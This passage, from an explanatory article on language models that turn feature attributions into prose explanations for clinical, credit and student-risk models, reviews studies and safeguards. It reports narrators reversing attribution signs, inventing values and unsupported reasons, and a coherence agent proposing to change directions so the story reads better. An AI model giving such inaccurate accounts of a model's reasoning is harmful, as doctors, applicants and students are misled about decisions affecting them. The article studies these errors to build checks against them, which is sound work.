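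Caruana and colleagues later used these data to train a model that adds up separate effects to make a prediction, and people can plot and inspect each effect. The plots again showed the effect of asthma, and a doctor could have had it removed. A gradient-boosted tree model has no such plots, so the minus sign in the attribution table may be the only warning a doctor gets about an individual patient.

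A narrator that changes the minus to a plus removes this warning but doesn't change the prediction. Suppose another patient with asthma has an estimated risk of 18% and the hospital's alert threshold is 20%. Asthma lowered her estimate by 4 percentage points, so without that reduction it would have been 22% and triggered an alert. If the narrator writes that asthma raised her risk, her doctor will think the model has already allowed for the danger and her risk is still below the threshold. The doctor would be better off with no narrative, because she might then ask whether the model had taken asthma into account.

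### Making the reasons fit the decision

Narrators also reverse attribution signs that agree with common sense when the signs don't fit the decision. In a third of Van den Bulck and colleagues' student cases, the three most important features had all lowered the predicted risk of failing, but the decision was still to assign remedial classes. The threshold was only 10%, so a good record could lower a student's risk a lot and still leave it above the threshold.

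In these cases, both Mistral models often presented the good features as problems. For students who had never failed a class, they generated the text "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". A correct narrative would have presented the main features as favourable but the risk as still above 10%. Hospitals that set a low alert threshold to avoid missing patients should expect the same situation.

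GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It wrote that employees with job offers from other companies "have had limited external offers", and interpreted this as a possible lack of confidence. It had replaced these employees' actual value with the most common one among employees predicted to stay. The prompt included that group's typical values for comparison, so reference values can cause errors as well as prevent them.

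### An audit of one credit narrative

Pratama and Tseng describe a more severe failure in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They built a credit model from 32,581 public loan records, combining four gradient-boosted tree models with a neural network. To write the narratives, they used Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model from 2023 that is small enough to run on ordinary hardware. They set it to always output the most probable next token so that its narratives would be reproducible.

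The prompt contained the applicant's details, the predicted risk of default and the four features with the largest attributions, which were averages of rescaled SHAP and LIME values. Each feature came with a signed number and the word "increases" or "decreases", so Phi-2 didn't have to work out the directions.

The applicant was a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The model estimated a 94% risk of default. Phi-2 wrote that the risk was high "due to their age, income, and home ownership status", and that the venture loan also increased it.

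| Feature | Attribution | Phi-2's narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Positive | Raises the risk |
| Venture loan | −0.072 | Raises the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises the risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises the risk |

Three of the four directions in the narrative are wrong. The paper also describes the narrative as reversing three of the four drivers in the prompt, but age wasn't one of those drivers, so Phi-2 took it from the applicant's details. Phi-2 left out the loan amount, which had an attribution almost three times as large as any other. An applicant who believed the narrative might conclude that a lower income would have helped.

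Pratama and Tseng attribute the errors partly to what Phi-2 had learned about credit in training. This could explain the error about the venture loan, which sounds risky, but not the one about income. Phi-2 listed a good income as a danger, although it lowers the risk according to both common sense and the attribution. A simpler explanation that fits all three errors is that Phi-2 presented everything it mentioned as a reason for the model's high-risk rating of the applicant, as the Mistral models did with the students.

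The paper presents the failure as evidence that strict prompts are not enough. As described, the prompt told Phi-2 to translate the attributions without drawing its own inferences, and to avoid numerals and jargon. But the template printed in the appendix contains none of these rules. It asks for two or three sentences that give the risk level and key factors, compare the case with typical patterns, and make a recommendation. The audit is therefore a weaker test of strict prompting than it appears, although the prompt did state the correct directions of the attributions.

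Pratama and Tseng also suspect that unstable attributions contributed to the failure, and they measured this in several ways:

- SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but largely disagreed on the order. Kendall's tau for the eight was 0.43, which could be due to chance, and LIME's top feature was only eleventh in SHAP.
- The four largest SHAP values made up 72% of an applicant's total absolute attribution on average, so a prompt with four features leaves out more than a quarter.
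- Changing the inputs by about 1% moved the predicted risk by 7.8 percentage points on average.
- Across 100 applicants, the loan grade had its more common sign in 76% of cases, the loan amount in 59% and income in only 53%.

The disagreement about order is a problem for this system because an average of two conflicting rankings may match neither. The sensitivity to small changes is also worrying, since a slightly different income on the form could change both the prediction and the reasons for it.

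The figure for income, which Pratama and Tseng compare to a coin flip, is less alarming. A feature gets one sign for people above the average and the other for people below it, as the formula for a linear model shows, so even a perfectly stable model could give about half the applicants a plus sign for income. Differences between applicants can't explain why Phi-2 wrote the opposite sign, though, because it was given the correct one for this applicant.

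Pratama and Tseng say that one audited case can't show how often such failures happen. The case also involves a small model that was almost three years old, and the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that a current model would do much better. Lenders and hospitals may still choose a small model because they can run it themselves without sending people's records to another company.

### Differences between social groups

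Errors that depend on a person's features can affect some groups more than others. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested this for sex, age, race and health, which they call protected attributes. None of the predictive models used these attributes. The narrators explained each decision from prompts that included the attributes, prompts that omitted them, and prompts that swapped one of them, for example by labelling a woman's record as a man's. If swapping only the label changes the narrative, the label is the likely cause. A difference between groups that remains without the labels must come from the other features.

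After correction for multiple comparisons, 19 differences in accuracy were significant, none of them in GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of these differences came from the features. For example, in the data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that more experience suggests commitment. About half of the women had this much experience, but only a quarter of the men did, so GPT-4o mini got the sign of the most important feature right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men.

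The narrator made this error whatever the person's group, and its accuracy hardly changed when the researchers labelled young employees as older. Withholding the protected attributes therefore doesn't solve the problem. Without them, GPT-4o mini invented more values, and the accuracy of the values in women's narratives fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. The researchers don't explain why.

The labels had more influence on what the narratives mentioned. GPT-4o mini mentioned health in 28% of the narratives for students in poor health and 2% of those for students in good health. When the researchers labelled the healthy students as having bad health, their figure rose to 44%. Nearly half of the mentions for students in poor health included a claim that health affects results, although the prompt specified that the model being explained hadn't used it. A student who believed this claim might reasonably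 complain of discrimination that hadn't taken place.

Outside the student data, 45 of the 46 mentions of protected attributes were statements that the model had not used them. These statements are accurate, but they use up part of the narratives' 250-word limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate narrator in the study, included such a statement for 38% of the non-white law school applicants and 12% of the white ones. When the researchers changed the non-white applicants' label to white, the share fell to 10%. Non-white applicants also got less explanation because of their race. Their narratives mentioned only 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, compared with 28% when it didn't.

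The researchers also found six differences in tone, which they measured by counting positive and negative words. On a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-4.1's narratives scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys in the student data. When the prompt labelled the girls as boys, their score fell to 0.36. Such a small difference may not matter to an individual reader. The word list also comes from research on product reviews, where "risk" counts as a negative word.

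Only GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the protected attributes were withheld. Each data set included 100 people, so smaller differences could have gone unnoticed. Hospitals would also find it hard to withhold these attributes, because clinical models often use age and sex as inputs. If age has the largest attribution, as it does for the pneumonia patient in model A, the narrator has to mention it.

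## Limiting what the language model can write

Phi-2 got three of the four directions in its narrative wrong, although its prompt stated the directions in words. Instructions alone can't prevent such errors, so some developers use ordinary code, which has access to the attribution table, to write the features, signs and values or to restrict what the language model writes. The following table lists four ways of doing this, from the strictest to the loosest.

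| Form | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Template: code writes every sentence | Features, signs and values match the table | Stiff wording; a mistake in the code affects every patient |
| Placeholders: the narrator writes prose with gaps, and code fills them | Whatever the code inserts matches the table | Emphasis, added reasons, causal wording, and claims outside the gaps |
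| Schema: the narrator fills in a form that accepts only certain entries | Features come from a fixed list, and signs are one of two words | A permitted entry can be the wrong one; free-text fields can contain anything |
| Quotation: the narrator writes freely but quotes a source for each claim | The quoted words are in the source | Signs, emphasis, added reasons and causal wording |

### Sentences written by code

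A template is a sentence with slots, such as "[Feature] ([value]) [raised/lowered] the estimate by [size] percentage points." Code chooses "raised" if the SHAP value is positive and "lowered" if it is negative. For the pneumonia patient in model A, a template that covers the three largest attributions gives this text:

> Estimated risk of death: 21% (average: 11%). Age (79 years) raised the estimate by 7 percentage points. Blood urea (11 mmol/L) raised the estimate by 5 percentage points. Asthma (yes) lowered the estimate by 4 percentage points. All other features together raised the estimate by 2 percentage points.

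The code has no medical knowledge that could turn the minus sign for asthma into a plus. It adds no reasons, and it orders the sentences by the size of their attributions. The developer chooses the causal wording once for all patients.

A specialist can check a template system before it processes any patient's data. A model with 40 features, like the one in CLARITY-AI, needs only 80 sentences, one for each feature and direction. But an error in a template recurs every time the template is used. The code in MedROAD V3 that described falling troponin as "rising" did so for every patient whose troponin fell, though one test with a falling value would have revealed the problem.

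Templates also produce clumsy sentences. A patient without asthma might read, "Asthma (no) raised the estimate by 1 percentage point." *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) used rules to turn SHAP values into 40 explanations, then corrected the grammar with Grammarly, a commercial writing tool. A hospital that produces thousands of explanations would have to write better templates or correct the text automatically, and an automatic editor could change the meaning.

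Some information may be best shown as numbers alone, without any sentence. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts handover documents for nurses at three hospitals in Taiwan. The system involves no predictive model, but its language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had to restate values from the patient's record, a task much like a narrator's. During testing, it sometimes gave an average body temperature that was not in the record.

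Chen and colleagues changed the prompts to forbid new values and inferences, and they required a nurse to check every document. They still considered the risk clinically unacceptable for vital signs, so they stopped using Gemini for these and displayed the recorded values directly. They kept Gemini for summarising text such as radiology reports, where it seemed more reliable, but they did not formally measure its accuracy. Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The logs don't record how many of these edits corrected errors, so a developer can't use them to judge how well the nurses' checks worked.

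### Prose with placeholders

A narrator can write more natural prose than a template while code still supplies the facts. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) introduced one such method, SymGen. The language model receives structured data and writes text that contains references to the data fields. Software then replaces each reference with the field's value and can highlight the inserted text so that readers can trace it to the data. In the paper's experiments, language models wrote fluent text this way with few or no examples in the prompt.

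For feature attributions, code can insert directions as well as values. The narrator might write:

> The model estimates her risk of death at {risk}, compared with an average of {base}. Her age ({age.value}) {age.effect} the estimate by {age.size}, and her blood urea ({urea.value}) {urea.effect} it by {urea.size}. Asthma {asthma.effect} it by {asthma.size}.

With the attributions from model A, this becomes:

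> The model estimates her risk of death at 21%, compared with an average of 11%. Her age (79 years) raised the estimate by 7 percentage points, and her blood urea (11 mmol/L) raised it by 5 percentage points. Asthma lowered it by 4 percentage points.

With the attributions from model B, the same text would correctly report that asthma raised the estimate by 6 points, but it would mention this last, after two effects of 2 points each. The placeholders guarantee that the numbers and directions are correct, but they don't ensure that the largest effect gets the most emphasis.

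The narrator can also put a placeholder in the wrong place. If it writes "her blood urea ({age.value})", the reader sees a blood urea of 79 years. Placeholders that stand for whole claims prevent this. For example, code could replace {asthma.claim} with "asthma (yes) lowered the estimate by 4 percentage points", so the feature, value and sign stay together. The narrator would then only arrange the claims and write the text between them.

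That text can still mislead. A narrator could write "Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and {asthma.claim}", which contradicts itself for model A, or follow the placeholder with an added reason, such as "because inhalers protect the lungs". It could also ignore the placeholder and write that asthma raised the risk. Code can reject any text with digits outside the placeholders, which catches most invented values. Directions are harder to check because English has many ways to express them, such as "worsened" or "counted against her". Placeholders therefore prevent errors in values better than errors in direction, although the weaker narrators made most of their errors in direction.

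One way to reduce this risk is to hide the signs of the attributions from the narrator, much as Burton and colleagues hid the feature names. Without the sign for asthma, the narrator can't invent a reason for it. But it also can't choose between "and" and "but" when linking features, so the prose will probably read more like a template.

### Decoding restricted to a schema

A schema is a machine-readable description of a form. For each claim in an explanation, it might require a "feature" field containing one of the five feature names, an "effect" field containing either "raised" or "lowered", and a "reason" field containing any text. Software can then prevent the language model from writing anything that doesn't fit the form.

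A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and selects a token. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes how software can restrict this process so that the output follows a schema. The software works out from the text so far which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, blocks the others, and selects one of the remaining tokens. It adds that token to the text and repeats these steps until it selects the token that ends the output.

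To block a token, the software sets its score to minus infinity before it calculates the probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If *zᵢ* is the score of token *i* and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the probabilities become

$$p_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j\in A}e^{z_j}} & \text{if } i\in A\\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The software can work out the allowed tokens for every point in the form in advance, so this hardly slows the language model down.

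The output always fits the schema, but it can still be false. Suppose a narrator is filling in the "effect" field for asthma in model A, where the correct answer is "lowered". It gives "raised" a probability of 0.5, "lowered" 0.3 and "reduced" 0.2. The schema blocks "reduced", a correct synonym for "lowered", so the probability of the wrong answer, "raised", increases to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

Developers can avoid this by generating a separate schema for each patient from the attribution table. Once the narrator has entered "asthma" as the feature, the schema allows only "lowered" as the effect. This guarantees that the sign matches the table, but only because the code chooses it, as it does with a placeholder. The narrator can still write anything in the "reason" field unless the developer removes the field or limits it to a list of approved reasons.

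Schemas can also change how well a language model does its task. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) tested language models on producing structured data such as orders and invoices. One model's accuracy rose from 0% when the prompt only asked for JSON, a common data format, to 75% when software enforced the schema, while that of Hermes-4-405B fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) attributes such effects to the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validation software. Its test system checks separately whether an output has a valid structure and whether the answer is correct. Developers of narrators need to measure both, because a system could produce only valid forms and still get a quarter of the signs wrong.

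Some developers try to control the form of the output through the prompt alone. In *A deterministic large language model (LLM) framework*, Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2025) tested a GPT-based system that recommends anaemia treatment for dialysis patients according to a hospital's protocol. Its recommendations followed the protocol in 96 of 300 simulated cases when the prompt was loosely worded, and in all of another 300 when the prompt contained the detailed rules and a fixed set of output fields.

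The second prompt also contained more of the protocol, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the fixed fields. A perfect score on 300 cases is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, which matters for drug doses. Fixed rules determine the correct recommendation from six numbers, so ordinary code could apply them without this risk. Code could also read a sign from an attribution table without it.

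### Quotations with source identifiers

The loosest restriction lets the language model write in its own words but requires a quotation and a source identifier for each claim. Software can then search the source for the quoted words.

In *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome*, Arvan, Feinstein and colleagues (2026) plan to combine such a check with a schema. Their language model will search medical notes for signs of a connective tissue disorder that doctors often miss. It will have to mark the exact words that mention a symptom, and software will discard any marked text that isn't in the original note. A schema will then limit which labels the model can use, for example to present, absent or hypothetical for each symptom.

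Arvan and colleagues distinguish text that the language model made up from a wrong choice among the permitted labels. If a note reads "denies joint pain" and the language model labels joint pain as present, the quotation is genuine and the label is permitted, but the label is wrong. They plan to report such errors separately but have no results yet.

A quotation from the patient's record, like a retrieved guideline, contains no information about the predictive model. If the pneumonia patient's admission note includes "known asthmatic, uses inhaler daily", a narrator could quote this to support the claim that asthma lowered the estimate or the claim that asthma raised it.

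A claim about the prediction needs a different source, the row of the attribution table it came from. Software can store a provenance record with each explanation, containing the row, the version of the predictive model and the attribution method, and the identifier of any quoted note. An auditor could then trace "asthma lowered the estimate" to −0.04 in the table and "known asthmatic" to the admission note.

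### EviGen

*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) combines quotations with attributions. Its system, EviGen, predicts outcomes from medical records too long for a doctor to read in full. Software divides the notes into passages of about 200 tokens, and an embedding model turns each passage and each diagnosis code into a list of numbers.

The predictive model has 8 or 12 learned queries, which are also lists of numbers. Training adjusts them until they pick out passages that help predict the outcome, so nobody has to specify the risk factors in advance. A query is active only if the patient's record as a whole is similar enough to it. Each active query retrieves the four passages or codes most similar to it, and a neural network combines everything retrieved into a probability. Integrated Gradients then gives each retrieved passage a signed attribution.

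The narrator receives the passages with the largest attributions, together with their identifiers. For each passage, it writes a section containing a short summary, a verbatim quotation with its source, a "reasoning" field and the attribution. It also writes a closing paragraph that relates the sections to each other. String matching then checks the quotations, and a separately trained language model, the verifier, flags doubtful statements.

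Li and colleagues tested EviGen on three tasks. The first was to predict death within a year of the last hospital discharge for 13,394 patients in MIMIC-IV. The second was to predict a later diagnosis of autism from the records of 9,597 children up to 18 months of age, and the third was to predict a later diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the records of 9,756 children up to age three. The children's records averaged more than 100,000 tokens.

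For comparison, four language models with no training on the outcomes made their own predictions and wrote rationales in the same format. They received either the full record or passages that software had retrieved using a fixed list of known risk factors. EviGen had an AUC of 0.871 for death, 0.730 for autism and 0.704 for ADHD, while the best results from these models were 0.831, 0.691 and 0.615. A small Llama model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the same patients did slightly better than EviGen for death (0.881) but worse for autism (0.663) and ADHD (0.560).

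### What EviGen's faithfulness score measures

Li and colleagues define a rationale as faithful if the patient's record supports its claims. Each rationale has five sections and must pass 22 checks. Ten use string matching to test whether each source exists and contains the quoted words. For the other twelve, GPT-4o reads the rationale without the record and judges whether the reasoning follows from the quotations and adds no facts. The table shows the percentage of rationales that passed all 22 checks, with passages retrieved by the fixed list and with EviGen.

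| Narrator | Death, fixed list | Death, EviGen | Autism, fixed list | Autism, EviGen | ADHD, fixed list | ADHD, EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.7 | 58.8 | 12.5 | 41.9 | 14.2 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 56.3 | 64.0 | 64.6 | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 43.2 | 52.5 | 46.0 | 48.1 | 47.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.0 | 64.6 | 55.8 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 60.8 |

EviGen did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Rationales based on the full record did worst, with 0.4% to 33.4% passing. Restricting the format helped more than improving the choice of passages in a further experiment on the mortality data, where Li and colleagues tested the two separately. Having the narrator reason about one ranked passage at a time raised the pass rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, and selecting passages by attribution instead of similarity to the fixed list added 3 to 12.

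Even so, at least three in ten of EviGen's rationales failed one or more checks, many because of their quotations. Depending on the narrator and task, between 14% and 51% of the rationales had at least one quotation or source that didn't match, even though the passages were in the prompt. With GPT-4o mini on the mortality data, 73% of rationales passed the quotation and source check. If errors occurred independently, about 94% of individual quotations were correct. Code could eliminate these errors by copying each sentence the narrator selects, just as it fills in placeholders.

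The string matching also accepts any quotation that is at least 90% similar to the source, so that small differences in punctuation don't matter. One of the notes in the paper contains "He did not have evidence of significant volume overload" (excess fluid). If a narrator left out "not", the altered quotation would score about 92% and pass. The exact matching that Arvan and colleagues plan would catch this.

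None of the 22 checks involves the predictive model, so a rationale could have the wrong attribution next to every quotation and still pass them all. Each attribution also applies to a whole passage, but the narrator quotes only one or two sentences from it. In the paper's main example, an attribution of +0.3120 appears below a quotation about a heart patient's changing weight, but something else in the same passage may have influenced the prediction more.

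Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the attributions identify useful passages. When the model that predicts death received only the five passages with the largest attributions, its AUC was 0.868, almost the same as with everything it normally retrieves. With the five passages most similar to the fixed list, its AUC was 0.661. This suggests that the top passages contain most of the information the model needs, but similar overall accuracy doesn't show that each patient's prediction stayed the same or that the attributions have the right signs.

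The narrator still adds its own reasons in the "reasoning" field. In one example, the quotation shows that a child was born at 32 weeks, and the narrator adds that very preterm birth increases the risk of ADHD by altering the brain's white matter. Neither the quotation nor the attribution contains this mechanism. In another, the quotation shows that a hospital replaced a patient's usual diabetes drugs with insulin as needed. The narrator writes that this may indicate poorly controlled diabetes, but hospitals often make this change routinely.

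The prompt also requires the reasoning to agree with the sign of the attribution. This discourages sign errors, but it also makes the narrator justify odd signs, such as model A's negative sign for asthma.

### EviGen's verifier

The verifier is a Llama 3.1 8B model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to label each step of a rationale as correct or as containing a specific type of error, such as an invented fact, an altered attribution or a citation of the wrong document. They used rationales from EviGen's narrator as correct examples and had GPT-4o mini insert errors into copies of them to make incorrect ones.

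The verifier detected the inserted errors very well, with an AUC of 0.978, but was much less effective at ranking rationales without inserted errors. Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write ten rationales for each of 300 patients and ranked them by the verifier's score. GPT-4o judged the reasoning consistent in 57% of the rationales ranked first and 42% of those ranked last, but the rate did not decline steadily between those ranks.

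The verifier's training data may be part of the problem. EviGen's narrators failed at least one check in 35% to 48% of the mortality rationales, so some of the examples the verifier was trained to treat as correct probably contained errors. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise than those a narrator makes itself.

In the example about the heart patient, the verifier flagged one of 27 steps. In that step, the narrator had mentioned "declining exercise tolerance", but the quotation was only about the patient's weight. The verifier did not flag the doubtful inference about insulin. Li and colleagues describe the verifier as a preliminary screening tool and have not tested whether its flags help readers find errors.

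### The cost in readability

Restrictions make an explanation easier to check but can make it harder to read. Li and colleagues had seven medical students rate three kinds of explanation for the same 20 patients: EviGen's full output, a language model's free-form explanation, and a list of passages with their attributions and no narrative.

| Explanation | Overall (1–5) | Informativeness (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | System Usability Scale (0–100) |
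|---|---|---|---|---|
| EviGen | 3.49 | 3.29 | 3.12 | 70.0 |
| Free-form explanation | 3.34 | 2.86 | 3.10 | 83.6 |
| Passages and attributions only | 2.71 | 3.10 | 2.95 | 30.7 |

Six of the seven students preferred EviGen, but they found the free-form explanation easier to use. Li and colleagues suspect that the attributions and the verifier's flags were hard to interpret for students without a background in machine learning. The students could not see the patients' records and had to assume that the predictions and quotations were correct, so their ratings are weak evidence of accuracy. With only seven raters, the small differences may also be due to chance.

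The low score for the bare list doesn't mean that readers would dislike a template, because raw passages from medical notes are much harder to read than short sentences. The same caution applies to *LLMs for XAI* (2024), a pilot study in which 12 participants preferred narratives and 4 preferred bar charts. Wang, Song and Wang (2026) suggest in their review, *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, that a concise summary in words may suit an anaesthetist better than a SHAP chart during a procedure. They cite no data for this, and a template can also be concise.

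Feustel and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they studied template answers and language-model answers, but they relied on people's ratings. Nobody seems to have given clinicians the same attributions as a template and as a language model's narrative and then tested what they understood. Researchers could ask the clinicians which features mattered most and whether asthma had raised or lowered the estimate, and time their answers.

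## Checking and revising the text after it is written

A developer who wants freer prose than templates or placeholders allow can let the narrator write without restrictions and check the text before anyone reads it. Pratama and Tseng propose a minimal check of this kind in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, where their credit narrative got three directions wrong. A system that used it would follow these steps:

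1. List every feature that the narrative names as a reason, with the direction given for it.
2. Membership: confirm that each of these features has a row in the table that the narrator received.
3. Direction: compare each stated direction with the sign of the attribution.
4. Coverage: confirm that the features with the largest absolute attributions are on the list.
5. Release the narrative if it passes. Otherwise, return it to the narrator with the errors and start again at step 1. Withhold it if it still fails after a set number of attempts.

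Suppose that the narrator received the attributions from model A for the invented pneumonia patient and wrote:

> The model estimates a high risk of death, mainly because of her age. Her asthma and smoking history raise the risk further.

If the developer requires the three largest attributions to appear, the check gives these results:

| Feature | Direction in the narrative | Direction in the table | Result |
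|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Raised | Raised | Pass |
| Asthma | Raised | Lowered | Wrong direction |
| Smoking | Raised | No such row | Fails membership |
| Raised blood urea | Not mentioned | Raised | Fails coverage |

Pratama and Tseng require only the largest attribution to appear, so their version of the check would not reject the narrative for omitting urea. It would still reject the narrative because of asthma and smoking.

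The narrator might then write, "Age raised the estimate most, followed by blood urea. Asthma lowered it, because her inhaler protects her lungs." This version passes, although the narrator made up the reason about the inhaler. Pratama and Tseng therefore call their conditions necessary but not sufficient. Correcting a sign can produce a new ungrounded rationale, as it does here.

### Does the check need a language model?

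Pratama and Tseng write that the check takes microseconds and needs no model calls, labels or human review. This is true of steps 2 to 4, which compare a short list with a table. But step 1 turns prose into that list, and the paper describes no software for doing this.

A keyword search would be unreliable even on the short narrative Phi-2 wrote for the credit applicant. Phi-2 introduced its main reasons with "due to" instead of a verb such as "raises". The data set has separate columns for renting and owning a home, so the software would have to determine which one "home ownership status" refers to. Phi-2 also recommended monitoring the borrower's credit history. The length of that history is one of the credit model's features, so a keyword search could count the recommendation as a reason and report a membership error.

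Correct narratives can be just as hard to check. The sentence "Asthma usually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but here it lowered the estimate" contains wording for both an increase and a decrease. A developer could write rules for such cases, but they would work reliably only if the narrator kept to a few fixed phrases. In that case, placeholders would be simpler.

For free prose, the check therefore needs an extraction model or a person. An extraction model is cheap. He and Martens paid €10.70 to run five versions of their system on 100 narratives with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most expensive model they used, or about two cents per narrative and version. The more serious problem is that the extraction model makes its own mistakes.

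### A loop of checking and revising

He and Martens used such a check to drive revisions. Their system has up to four components, which they call agents:

- The narrator receives the original prompt with the attribution table, the current narrative and the feedback on it, and writes a new version.
- The evaluator consists of an extraction model and ordinary code. It reports which features have an error in rank, sign or value, but not what the correct entry is.
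- The critic looks up the correct entries and gives instructions, such as moving a sentence or changing an influence from positive to negative. In one version, code writes these instructions. In the other, a language model also summarises them.
- The coherence agent gets the narrative without the attribution table and suggests edits to make it flow better.

For the pneumonia narrative, the evaluator would report only a sign error for asthma, while the critic would instruct the narrator to describe asthma as lowering the risk.

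The simplest design has only the narrator and the evaluator. Two designs each add one version of the critic, and two more add a critic and the coherence agent. He and Martens tested all five designs with five language models, using the same model for every role within a system.

The narratives explained the predictions of random forests, which average many decision trees. Two of the five data sets were medical (diabetes and stroke), and the others were about exams, credit and football awards. Each data set supplied 20 cases, making 100 narratives, and each narrative covered the four largest SHAP values. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the drafts, so every system started from the same text. Each system could revise it twice. Without the coherence agent, revision stopped as soon as the evaluator found no errors.

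The table shows how many of the 100 narratives still had an error after revision, according to the evaluator.

| Language model | Evaluator only | Critic (language model) | Critic (code) | Coherence agent, critic (language model) | Coherence agent, critic (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 28 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 24 |
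| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 5 | 47 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 35 |

Claude's evaluator found errors in 30 of the drafts. The simplest design reduced that number to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. In the medical data, the number of faulty narratives fell from 5 to 1 for diabetes and from 7 to 0 for stroke.

Claude did worse with a critic, which is surprising because the critic supplies the correct answers. When He and Martens read the remaining narratives, they found many were arguably faithful and the evaluator had misread vague wording about which feature mattered more. The critic had told the narrator to reorder sentences and change nothing else, so the vague wording stayed. When the narrator had only the evaluator's general report, it sometimes rewrote more freely and added phrases like "the second most impactful factor", which are easier to extract. He and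 Martens conclude that the three designs without a coherence agent work about equally well for Claude.

The other models, except GPT-5, clearly benefited from the critic. Without the critic, DeepSeek left 14 faulty narratives, and He and Martens attribute 10 of these to feedback that didn't give the correct entry. The narrator's prompt included the entry in its attribution table, but DeepSeek often failed to use it. A critic written in code seems the sensible default, since it did about as well as the language model version and adds no model calls.

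### Eight features instead of four

Hospitals may want longer explanations. He and Martens repeated the experiment with narratives about eight features, using the critic written in code. The table compares the accuracies after two revisions.

| Language model | Rank, four features | Rank, eight features | Sign, four features | Sign, eight features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
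| GPT-5 | 0.968 | 0.829 | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.978 | 0.968 | 0.980 | 0.989 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.980 | 0.808 | 0.990 | 0.969 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.930 | 0.804 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

Accuracy fell most for the order of the features, although Claude and DeepSeek still performed well. Smaller changes in sign accuracy also matter, because a longer narrative contains more signs. Mistral's sign accuracy of 0.990 with four features means 4 wrong signs in 100 narratives, while 0.969 with eight features means about 25.

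### Why the coherence agent made narratives less faithful

The coherence agent mainly reduced rank accuracy. With Claude and the language-model critic, it fell from 0.905 to 0.860 after two revisions, while sign accuracy rose from 0.957 to 0.980. With Mistral, rank accuracy fell more, from 0.897 to 0.748.

The agent often suggested grouping all the factors with a positive influence. In a narrative about a loan applicant, for example, it flagged a negative factor that appeared between two positive ones. Grouping the positive factors makes the text smoother but breaks the order of importance. The agent also suggested changing a feature's direction or value so that the story would make more sense. Without the attribution table, it couldn't distinguish a harmless edit from one that contradicts the attributions.

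The schedule made this worse because the narrator received the coherence suggestions together with the corrections, and no later step corrected errors introduced in the final revision. Every narrative also went through both revisions, even if it was already correct. With Claude and the language-model critic, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 20 after the first revision, then rose to 28 after the second.

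Some harmful revisions don't affect the scores. One student had no absences, which slightly lowered the predicted chance of passing. The narrator wrote that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors", and the coherence agent proposed saying instead that the predictive model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors. This would turn a guess into a claim about the model that nothing in the table supports, but the scores wouldn't change because the rank, sign and value would stay the same.

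Other edits were useful. In one case, a 29-year-old patient was younger than average, but her age still slightly raised her predicted risk of diabetes. The agent suggested the word "paradoxically", which keeps the correct direction and alerts the reader that this direction is odd. A developer could try to keep such edits by polishing the text first and releasing the polished version only if it passes the check. He and Martens didn't test this order and left the conflict between the two kinds of feedback to future work.

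### Errors that survived revision

More revisions helped little. He and Martens allowed up to nine revisions with the code critic, but most models made nearly all their progress in the first two, and only Llama needed six. At the end, the evaluators still reported errors in 27 narratives across the five systems.

He and Martens attribute 23 of these to extraction mistakes caused by ambiguous wording. In the other four, the critic's instructions didn't fit the problem. For the narrative that introduced its least important feature with "most critically", the instructions were to move sentences that were already in the right place, so the phrase remained.

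None of the 27 involved counterintuitive attributions, which had been one of the main causes of errors in the drafts. This is encouraging for cases like model A's asthma. A narrator that first writes the sign you would expect from a textbook can usually fix it when code flags the mistake and supplies the correct one.

### Voting among extraction models

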